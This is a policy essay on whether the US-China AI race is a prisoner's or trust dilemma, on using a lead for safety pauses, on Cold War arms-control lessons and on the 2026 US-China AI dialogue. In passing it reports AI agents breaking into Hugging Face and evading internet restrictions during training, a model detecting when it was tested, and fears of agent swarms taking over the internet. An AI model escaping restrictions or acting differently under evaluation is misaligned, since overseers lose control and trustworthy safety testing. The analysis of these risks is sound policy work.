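People who oppose a pause in AI development often treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma. They reason that the United States should carry on and win if China stops, and has to carry on if China doesn't. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online forum post, disputes this. So do Katzke and Futerman (2025) in *The Manhattan Trap*, who argue that a race to superintelligence is a *trust dilemma*, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and races only because it expects the other to race.

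The difference depends only on what a side gets from racing alone. The first column of figures below comes from Katzke and Futerman's example, and the other column changes only that payoff. The numbers in their printed table fit their argument only if the column player's payoff comes first.

| What happens | Payoff in a trust dilemma | Payoff in a prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides hold back | 10 | 10 |
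| This side races alone | 2 | 12 |
| Both sides race | 1 | 1 |
| This side holds back alone | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a side should race even if it is certain that its rival will hold back. In the trust dilemma, the right choice depends on p, the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10p on average, while racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so holding back is better if p is above one ninth, or about 11 per cent. Because this threshold is so low, even quite unreliable ways of checking on a rival could be enough to justify holding back.

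That threshold depends on payoffs that Katzke and Futerman chose for illustration. If the payoff from racing alone were 9 instead of 2, a side would need to be more than 50 per cent sure that its rival would hold back. Their case therefore depends on showing that a country would gain very little from racing alone and winning. They give three reasons, all of which start from the racers' assumption that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage.

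The first danger is war. A state that expects its rival to gain the power to disarm it has reason to attack the rival's data centres before that happens. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the states that were behind regularly turned to military conflict. A racing country could avoid this danger if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence could do, but then those rivals would not be racing. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that war would follow. They find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over work that looks harmless, and they expect many leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. If so, racing alone is less dangerous than Katzke and Futerman suggest.

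Loss of control is a stronger reason for caution because it does not depend on how the rival reacts. An AI that could defeat any army could also defeat the army of the country that built it. It would probably give a decisive advantage only if its abilities improved too quickly for rivals to catch up, and such rapid improvement would leave little time to test ways of controlling it. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who expects AI to be powerful enough to justify a race should also expect it to be unusually dangerous, but they do not say how likely a loss of control is.

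Their last reason is that whoever controlled such a system could take over their own country. Members of Congress and most senior members of the Chinese Communist Party should worry about this. But a president or general secretary who expected to control the system might see that power as a benefit. How much this danger discourages a race therefore depends on who makes the decision.

Like defensive realists, Katzke and Futerman also assume that states care about survival and not about dominance. Mearsheimer would object that dominance is the surest way to survive, so a state that raced alone and kept control of its AI would gain enormously. An offensive realist might accept the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma column unless the risk of losing control was high.

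An example in their paper shows that even a state that cares only about survival will sometimes race. Suppose American officials see a 10 per cent chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if they don't. If they think a Chinese victory would be as bad as a loss of control, they will build it, because 10 per cent is less than 20. They would hold off if the chance of China building it fell below 10 per cent.

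Lower enmity could also change the decision. If a safe Chinese victory were only a quarter as bad as a disaster, and China also had a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its AI, then holding back would be about as bad as a 6.5 per cent chance of disaster. Officials who cared only about survival would then prefer to hold back.

### How bad a disaster has to be

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that can produce either kind of game. Two states each choose whether to race or pause. A state that wins after racing has a 15 per cent chance of causing a disaster, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, while a state that pauses takes no such risk. Winning safely is worth 1 and a disaster brings a loss of C. The loser of a safe race gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and plays the same role as enmity. In the model by Armstrong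 and colleagues, a disaster can be no worse than losing to a hated rival, but in this one it can be much worse.

In their main example W is 1, so the loser gets nothing. If the two states are equally capable and make the same choice, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. A state that races while its rival pauses wins 82 per cent of the time. Their formulas then give these payoffs:

| What happens | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 10 |
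|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| This side races alone | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |
| This side pauses alone | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |
| Type of game | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma | Each side pauses whatever the other does |

The game stops being a prisoner's dilemma when C, the loss from a disaster, reaches about 1.6 times the value of a win. At that point, a state no longer gains by racing against a paused rival. Racing raises its chance of winning by 32 percentage points, to 82 per cent, but a win then carries a 15 per cent risk of disaster, so the overall chance of disaster is 12 per cent. A disaster replaces a win worth 1 with a loss of C, so the gain and the loss are equal when 0.32 = 0.12 × (1 + C), which gives C as about 1.6 using unrounded figures. If C is above about 8.9, a state prefers to pause even if its rival races.

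We can also ask how high the risk has to be for a given C. If racing always raised the chance of winning by the same amount, a state would prefer to pause alongside its rival once the risk from racing passed about 0.39 divided by 1 + C. That is 19 per cent if a disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10 per cent if it is three times as bad, and 3.5 per cent if it is ten times as bad. (In the full model, taking more risk also makes a state faster, so these figures are only a guide.)

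Even in a trust dilemma, a state may still need a lot of trust in its rival before it should pause. At C = 3, it should pause only if it is at least 48 per cent sure that its rival will do the same. At C = 6, it needs to be only 13 per cent sure, close to the figure in Katzke and Futerman's example. Their optimism about cooperation therefore makes sense if governments think a disaster would be several times as bad as victory would be good, but much less sense if they think it would be only slightly worse.

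Less hostile rivals need less fear of disaster to hold back. If W were 0.5 instead of 1, so that the loser of a safe race got half as much as the winner, two equal states would both be willing to pause once C reached 0.3 instead of 1.6. The result also depends on how much speed a state gains by racing. Roussel and colleagues found that both states become more willing to pause when the outcome is more uncertain, because racing then improves a state's odds by less.

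A lead is less helpful in this model than in the one by Armstrong and colleagues. A large lead makes the leader more willing to pause, but it also gives the state behind more reason to race. Suppose the leader would win 90 per cent of the time if both paused. At C = 2 it would pause even if its rival raced, but the rival would race because that raises its chance of winning from 10 to 33 per cent. For both to pause, C would have to be at least 3.7, compared with 1.6 for two equal states.

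Other models also differ in which benefits and risks they include. According to Roussel and colleagues, the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, includes the returns that AI brings before anyone reaches AGI. These returns make a pause less attractive, since a country that stops gives up useful products as well as its chance of winning. In another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) found that adding the growing risk of catastrophe to the game could create conditions for cooperation.

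Two states can also race even when both expect to lose by it. In the table, when C is 3, each state's expected payoff is slightly below zero if both race, but it would be lower still if that state paused alone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls such a situation the "suicide region" and doubts that voluntary pauses would help, because they leave the payoffs unchanged. That is a good objection in a prisoner's dilemma, but in a trust dilemma a pause can work with the same payoffs if each side has enough reason to expect the other to keep to it.

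Whether governments are in a trust dilemma depends on how bad they believe a disaster would be. Roussel and colleagues think the belief that it would be severe is spreading, and cite opinion polls, warnings from researchers and the AI safety institutes that several governments have set up since 2023. But voters and scientists do not decide whether to race, and two of the co-authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has argued against regulating AI by citing the fear of losing ground to competitors. They also quote a warning that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind, much as some people during the Cold War said they would rather be dead than live under communism.

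A pause will hold only if both governments take the danger seriously. Suppose Washington puts C at 3 and Beijing puts it at 1. Beijing will race whatever Washington does, and Washington will then prefer to race too. An American promise to pause would not change Beijing's decision, but evidence that convinced Chinese leaders of the danger might.

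## Whether a lead makes caution possible

Convincing Beijing that AI is dangerous could take years, so some Americans want to stay well ahead of China, which would let them be careful in the meantime without Chinese agreement. If American companies are 12 months in front and spend six of those months testing a dangerous new system, they still have a six-month lead when they start again. Companies level with a rival have no time to spare. The same is true in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, where a leader can take more precautions the further ahead it is.

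In the strongest version of the argument, a country should build up its lead first and use it when models are nearly dangerous, because a month of caution would achieve much more then than years earlier. *Against racing to AGI*, which opposes racing, gives two reasons why safety research may have to wait for advanced models. Results from weak systems may not hold for strong ones, and strong systems could do some of the research themselves.

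### From Aschenbrenner to Amodei

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) that the United States could "cash in" parts of a healthy lead by doing extra safety work once AI began to improve itself rapidly (quoted in Rendall et al.). He also wanted the United States to use its lead in negotiations. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it should offer to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and stay out of China's internal affairs if China accepted rules on safety and on the spread of the technology.

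Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted a lead mainly for political reasons when he published *Machines of Loving Grace* that October. He proposed that a coalition of democracies secure its chip supply, deny chips to its adversaries and use AI to become militarily superior. The coalition would then share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it, until even its adversaries found it better to stop competing. The essay was about what AI could achieve, and it said little about using the lead to improve safety.

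By September 2026 Amodei wanted to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. His plan starts with outside evaluators who work inside each company with much the same access as its employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

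Amodei would have American companies slow down only by as much time as they are ahead of projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, according to the summary of his essay in Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026). The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants to keep chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to stop it from stealing or distilling American models. In November he repeated in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a full pause was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

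### What the argument assumes about China

The argument that a lead makes caution possible applies to either country. If China were 12 months ahead, it could also stop for six months and still be ahead. Anyone who argues that an American lead would be better for the world therefore also has to argue that Beijing would be more careless with AI than Washington, or would do worse things with it.

Aschenbrenner argued mostly from fear of what Beijing would do, since he thought superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent. But his proposed deal also requires the Party to believe an American promise not to interfere, at a time when it could no longer defend itself if the United States broke that promise. Friedberg doubts the Party would believe such a promise even today. Amodei was more hopeful in 2024, because he thought authoritarian governments might eventually accept a good enough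 offer.

In a 2026 essay, Amodei also accuses Chinese projects of carelessness. In a passage that Bauschard quotes, he predicts that they will "run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay. He wants to slow down because an American company lost control of its agents, and he writes that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Chinese companies may well be more careless, but he would need to give evidence for that.

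An American official who only wanted the United States to be safe could make the same argument without mentioning the Party, and a Chinese official could then make it with equal justification.

### How much time there is to spend

Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, but the American lead seems shorter than that. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts it at about nine months, adding two to Epoch AI's estimate of about seven because American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them. A year's delay would therefore put China ahead if it kept up its present speed.

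But China's speed might not last, because it depends partly on American progress. ChinaTalk compares Chinese companies to cyclists who ride close behind the leader to save energy. The companies distil American models, copy methods that American companies have already shown to work, and buy training data a few months later, when it is cheaper. The Institute for Progress estimates that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. It estimates that this should put the American companies about 13 months ahead, but that distillation closes about half of that gap.

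If American companies held each new model for an extra six months before release, Chinese companies would have to learn from models six months older. ChinaTalk concludes that a slowdown would probably reduce the American lead without ending it, and that delaying releases might even widen it. The article says the evidence for the distillation estimate is scarce. Even if the estimate is right, the lead would be only 13 or 14 months without any copying, near the bottom of the range Amodei wants.

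Delaying releases also does little to prevent accidents inside the companies. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, not while working for a customer. To prevent such accidents, a company has to change how it trains and tests its models, which may slow the research itself.

The time available could grow if companies stopped the copying. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data distillers can collect by 90 to 99 per cent, but it expects attackers to find ways round them. ChinaTalk describes a campaign by Alibaba, reported in September 2026, that involved 151 million exchanges, more than nine times the total in Anthropic's February complaint.

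### Whether the leader would stop

A country can also use its lead to get further ahead. Aschenbrenner assumed that Washington would care about safety when the time came, but Rendall and colleagues object that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

The American record from 2024 is not encouraging either. Chinese companies were far behind that year, yet OpenAI disbanded its team working on controlling superintelligence, after reportedly failing to give it the 20 per cent of computing power it had promised. Amodei could answer that models were still too weak for a slowdown to be useful, which is a fair defence of not pausing but does little to excuse withholding computing power promised for research.

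OpenAI's closest competitors are American, so the US lead over China does not give OpenAI seven spare months. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out that a company that holds back loses customers, investors and researchers to its rivals every week. In 2025 OpenAI wrote into its safety rules that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. A lead over China gives the US government room to slow all American companies together, but someone still has to organize the slowdown. This is why Amodei wants the companies to coordinate. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* says this would require an exemption from antitrust law.

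Anthropic's own strategy has a similar problem. Amodei calls it a "race to the top", in which a successful company adopts good safety practices and others copy them to compete for staff and customers. He says this works best for the leading company, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic pulls its competitors towards superintelligence as well as better practices. Whether the strategy does more good than harm depends on how good the practices are, and he considers them badly inadequate.

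### What China might do in the meantime

Amodei thinks a large lead would leave room for caution, but Bauschard warns that it could convince Beijing it had little time left to act. He cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics wrote that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort if they believed American companies were close to AGI. Rendall and colleagues are less worried about such attacks. They think one would be most likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed, which is when Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to stop and work on safety.

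Theft is a less dramatic threat but a much more likely one. A company that tests a finished model for six months gives spies another six months to steal it, and if they succeed, the lead is gone. Better security would help, which is why Amodei includes it in his plan, but it would also make the rival more nervous about what it can no longer see.

Anthropic replies that a close contest is more dangerous than a lopsided one. It compares two scenarios for 2028, one where democracies have a commanding lead and one where China is close to the frontier, and expects the second to be destabilising. That may be true once a lead is established, but the United States would first have to pull ahead, and China would see this happening and could react.

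The two uses of a lead, gaining time and gaining leverage, also conflict. A lead has to frighten China to make it accept a deal, but the more it frightens China, the more reason China has to attack, steal the technology or speed up its own work. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues expect a longer lead to give Washington both more time and more leverage in negotiations. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons did not lead to an agreement. In 1946 the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs once an international system of control was in place, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. China might be more willing to bargain over AI if it thought the technology itself could destroy it, but then much of that willingness would come from its fear of AI rather than from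 the American lead.

Chinese reactions to Amodei's first essay were hostile. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Global Times called it an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American hegemony. Beijing would say this about almost any proposal that kept the chip controls, but the description has some basis, because Amodei does want to slow China down more than he wants to slow America down.

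A careful leader also has to worry about the country behind it. Even if the United States uses its seven months to build a safe system, China could then build an unsafe one. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that an AI out of control would not spare the members of a coalition. Amodei hopes that well-built AI will be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. The United States could also give China its safety methods, as it gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Neither country wants the other to lose control of its AI, so the leader could share these methods without giving up much of its advantage.

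### Who controls the leader

Aschenbrenner feared what a dictatorship would do with superintelligence, but Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly on it could create a dictator in America, where the same tools of surveillance and persuasion would work.

This is mainly an objection to letting a few people control very powerful AI, with or without a lead. Equally good Chinese systems would do little to protect Americans from their own president. A crash programme under one government agency would increase the danger, while several companies with outside evaluators would make it harder for anyone to misuse AI in secret. Amodei's plan includes such evaluators, but he also asks the companies to coordinate, which they would have to do without becoming a cartel. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition is dangerous but does not want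 the industry to regulate itself, especially since Anthropic is currently winning.

### The race argument in Washington

American politicians have mostly used fear of China to argue for developing AI faster, and have said much less about what to do with a lead. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI its leading recommendation, although China had not said it was trying to build AGI.

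The Trump administration called its AI Action Plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race* and promised to remove regulations that it thought were holding companies back. It also supported safety research on understanding and controlling AI models, but it treated winning as the goal and did not say when a winner should slow down.

Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate's commerce committee, argued at a May 2025 hearing called "Winning the AI Race" that the United States should beat China by innovating faster. He said that light rules had helped American innovation in the early internet, and that European-style regulation would hold it back. Later that month the House of Representatives voted to ban states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters warned that America would otherwise lose to China. In July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, with even Cruz's own party rejecting it despite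 the warnings about China.

Part of Cruz's argument is reasonable. Fifty different sets of state rules could burden small companies while doing little for safety, and a country that regulates badly can lose an industry. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri argues that the broader claim that countries must give up safety rules to stay ahead depends on three assumptions: that a lead will last, that rules slow companies down a great deal, and that the extra speed makes a country safer overall.

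Abiri disputes the first assumption with figures showing that the gap between American and Chinese models on some tests fell from nine to two per cent in 13 months. Those figures are old, and they create a problem for Amodei as well as for Cruz. If leads disappear within months, it makes little sense to give up safety for one, but the leader also has little time to slow down for safety. Abiri replies to the second assumption that good rules can help companies innovate. Much of the research he cites concerns environmental regulation, where a company can often comply by using less energy or material. A rule that delays a training run might bring no such saving.

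Companies also cite the race with China to oppose some restrictions that have little to do with safety. *Against racing to AGI* notes that OpenAI did this when it argued against limits on training AI with copyrighted material. Because the same argument can be made against any rule, it does little to show which rules would be dangerous to keep.

Trump rejected Amodei's slowdown plan within days. He called fear of AI a "hoax", according to The New Indian Express, and wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, nothing else would matter. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) defended Trump's instincts. Statements like these make a country think it would lose more by coming second, which makes caution harder in every model of a race.

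Trump's later conduct was less consistent. At the end of September, he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord. Amodei notes that it encouraged steps similar to his embedded evaluators. In Shenzhen in November, Trump gave friendly assurances to Xi, his only serious competitor. A president who believed that whoever won AI would win everything should have found that hard to do. Trump may just have been polite, or he may use the race mainly as an argument against regulation at home.

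### The staff letter and the pauses

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help with an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted governments to be able to slow AI, but did not ask the United States to do so alone. Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support. The Institute for Progress similarly recommends that Washington use its talks with China to prepare guidelines and ways to verify them, while extending the American lead.

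The companies then stopped some of their work without waiting for an agreement. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said at the end of that month that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent got round its internet restrictions during training, and the company paused further training of its most capable models, saying it would resume only when confident in additional safeguards.

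These pauses disprove the simplest version of the claim that rivalry leaves no room for restraint. OpenAI stopped even though Anthropic, Google and several Chinese companies could have used the time to gain on it. But two weeks is about 7 per cent of a seven-month lead, so OpenAI gave up very little to China. The pauses are also weak evidence that companies use their time to settle whether a model is safe. OpenAI released its Astra model even though, according to 80,000 Hours, the model detected about half the time that it was being tested, and the outside testers said they could not determine whether it was safe.

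A company also has reasons to stop that a state may not have. If its agents attack another firm, it can face lawsuits, lose customers and provoke new laws. It doesn't expect a competitor to conquer it, and it can rely on its government for protection. A government that believed a rival would use AI to disarm it might accept accidents that would ruin a company.

The June order that took two Anthropic models offline for 18 days shows that the US government will sometimes put security ahead of an American company's sales, even when Chinese companies are competing for the same users. But Anthropic could continue its research, so the government did not have to give up any of its lead in building more capable models.

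Chinese companies face a different choice because they are behind. A leader that pauses loses some of its lead but usually stays in front, while a follower that pauses falls further behind. In September, ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* described Zhipu and Moonshot as still "turning the crank". If they carried on during a much longer American pause, Washington would have to decide how much of its lead it was willing to give up.

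## What rival governments have agreed about AI

The United States could slow its AI development without giving up its lead if China slowed down too, but neither government has agreed to that. They have agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to warn each other about accidents. The United States and the Soviet Union went much further, limiting and destroying some of their most important weapons while each still had thousands of nuclear warheads.

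### What the Cold War rivals could check

In May 1972 President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two arms agreements in Moscow. One limited missile defences, and the other roughly froze each country's number of long-range missile launchers. Less than three weeks earlier, American aircraft had mined the harbours of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally, so the two governments did not need good relations to make a deal.

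The United States and the Soviet Union could check each other's compliance without inspectors, because satellites could count missile silos and spot large radars. Both countries promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide weapons from them. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk that was not yet working. The missile defence treaty did not allow a radar there, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the breach and agreed to take the radar down.

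The 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile launchers but not warheads, which could not be counted by satellite. Both countries put more warheads on each missile, adding thousands of warheads while the number of launchers barely changed. An AI agreement that limited chips could fail in a similar way if developers found ways to do more with each chip.

The 1987 treaty between Reagan and Gorbachev banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two-thirds of them Soviet. A total ban is easier to check than a limit because a single missile proves a breach. The treaty let American inspectors watch the gates of a Soviet missile factory for 13 years, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The Soviet factory made a permitted missile that resembled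 a banned one, so the Americans could X-ray what came out.

Those inspections ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of testing and deploying a banned missile, which Russia denied, and withdrew from the treaty in 2019. People who think rivalry depends on regimes can explain the 1987 treaty by noting that Gorbachev was already opening up Soviet politics. It is harder for them to explain what was agreed in 1972 under Brezhnev, who was not doing so.

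Both countries also signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, but it did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its germ weapons programme soon afterwards and eventually employed tens of thousands of people in it. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which the Soviet government blamed on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Satellites were little help because a laboratory can use much the same equipment for vaccines and for weapons.

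The two rivals therefore kept fairly well to the limits they could check, but the Soviet Union massively broke one they couldn't. Motives may partly explain this, since a government that plans to cheat will prefer a treaty without inspections. AI has something in common with both missiles and biological weapons. A very large data centre is as easy to see from above as a missile silo, but like a laboratory, it looks the same from outside whatever people use it for.

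### From Geneva to Washington

China and the United States signed a declaration on AI risks at a British summit in November 2023. Two weeks later Biden and Xi agreed to hold official talks on AI, and their delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The delegations issued no joint statement and did not meet again before Biden left office.

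In Peru that November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The promise was easy to make, because few leaders want a machine to start a nuclear war without them, and neither country can check whether the other keeps it. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep such a promise. They think a weaker state that is losing ground might be tempted to automate, as the Soviet Union did with the "dead hand" system it built to help it retaliate even if its leaders were dead.

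Official AI talks resumed slowly under Trump. When he visited Beijing in May 2026, neither government's account mentioned their growing competition over technology, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. But Fudan University (2026) thought the meeting had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic dialogue between the two countries. In July Reuters reported plans for official talks. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington wanted the talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage. On 20 September the two countries' trade negotiators also discussed AI in New York, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

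Trump and Xi then met in Washington, but the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Each government instead published its own list of results. The American list is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times quotes the fact sheet's passage on AI in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese list is in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

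| | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warning channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Terminology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

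The two passages are nearly identical apart from their terminology, so the two governments seem to have agreed on the wording. The different terms probably don't matter much, since Washington now uses "super intelligence" for advanced AI in general. Neither passage limits what either country may build or describes how they would verify a limit.

### What a warning channel could do

The texts do not define an incident either. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what would be serious enough to report and what each side would have to tell the other. The United States and the Soviet Union were more specific in 1971, when they promised to notify each other immediately of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war.

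Experts interviewed by VOA suggested possible definitions. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chan's definition would produce fewer warnings, but they might come too late to prevent the harm. Triolo's might require officials to report many minor break-ins.

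The governments cannot report accidents they don't know about. Triolo said both would first need rules that make large AI companies report serious incidents to them, and probably technical staff to assess the reports. He also thought the channel would last only if both sides protected the sensitive information shared through it. An American company that described how its agents had escaped would reveal to China something about its best systems, and perhaps about weaknesses that Chinese hackers could use.

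The recipient also has to believe the warning. If an American AI agent damaged a Chinese power station, Beijing might suspect a deliberate attack, especially if Washington called only after Chinese investigators had traced the damage to the agent. A record of prompt warnings about small accidents could make it easier to believe that a big one was unintended.

The military hotlines between China and the United States give some reason to doubt that an AI channel would stay open in the kind of crisis it was meant for. Beijing suspended one hotline in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. The governments agreed in November 2023 to restore the suspended hotline but did not use it much, according to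 UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Beijing has refused contact as a form of protest, and it could do the same with an AI channel.

The Chinese and American militaries are trying to improve how they communicate in a crisis. China's Foreign Ministry announced on 26 September that they would complete a memorandum on crisis communication, and a new working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The Pentagon gave no details of any agreement. It would help if the AI channel connected technical staff who regularly discussed routine problems. They would already know each other when a crisis came, and politicians might be less inclined to end their talks.

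### The November talks

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the new US–China AI dialogue was meant to protect both countries from AI risks and prevent misunderstandings. He also expected the two governments to share good ways of testing advanced models before release. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), by the Russian state agency Sputnik, quotes the speech, which he gave to the National Committee on US–China Relations. Shared testing methods would be more useful than general talk about risk, because developers in both countries could use them without revealing their models.

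The exchange promised for November seems to have been the presidents' own meeting, as the Korea Times had interpreted the White House text in September. Trump and Xi talked for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November about subjects including AI, Iran, Taiwan and trade. It is unclear whether specialists met separately. If they didn't, there was little time for the kind of first exchange that Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University had considered most realistic, in which each country explains how it sees the risks of advanced AI and what it can do about them at home.

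The next day Bessent told the American television channel CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (News, 2026). But VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included this. In the Chinese account, reported by Global Times, Xi wanted AI always to remain under human control, which is vaguer and does not mention armed forces.

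The Shenzhen understanding therefore covers much more than the 2024 statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons, but it is less firmly established. Bessent also described it in two ways, with very different consequences. In the same interview he also said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Both navies, for example, have guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles because a sailor would react too slowly. The first version would seem to forbid this, while the second would allow it.

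"Involved" is also vague. An officer who has 30 seconds to approve a list of targets chosen by a machine is involved, but may not be deciding much. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council agreed with the two leaders that armies need clear limits on which decisions stay with people, because commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. He told VOA that researchers still lacked concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Without such scenarios, negotiators will find it hard to say which decisions matter most.

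Bessent said the competition over AI would not affect the understanding. He may be right, since neither country gives up much by making the promise. But an army that thought it would lose a war by waiting for human approval would have a strong reason to break the promise, and its enemy could not easily tell whether a person or a program had given the order.

The presidents also signed a declaration with Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, repeating that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Reagan and Gorbachev first used this sentence in 1985, two years before they signed their missile treaty. Russia, China, the United States, Britain and France repeated it in January 2022, and Russia made nuclear threats the following month when it invaded Ukraine. Governments give up little by making such statements, so they are weak evidence of whether an agreement with real limits will follow.

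### Would either country slow down?

Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that this was also China's position, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep the development of AI under human control, but he did not confirm Trump's account of China's position. Keeping AI under human control is compatible with developing it as fast as possible, provided developers can control what they build.

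After Shenzhen, Trump said the two countries could establish safeguards together but added that "whoever wins SI wins" (Global Times, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026). Cui Fan, a Chinese economist quoted in the article, thought Washington wanted to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. Beijing would have little reason to accept a slowdown in AI development on those terms.

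Some Chinese scientists have asked for more than their government has. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, joined Western researchers at a meeting in Beijing to call for "red lines", including a ban on AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. Such a ban would slow the most dangerous work and leave ordinary products alone, so Beijing might accept it more easily than a general slowdown. But compliance would be unusually hard to check, because a rival could do this work entirely inside its own computers.

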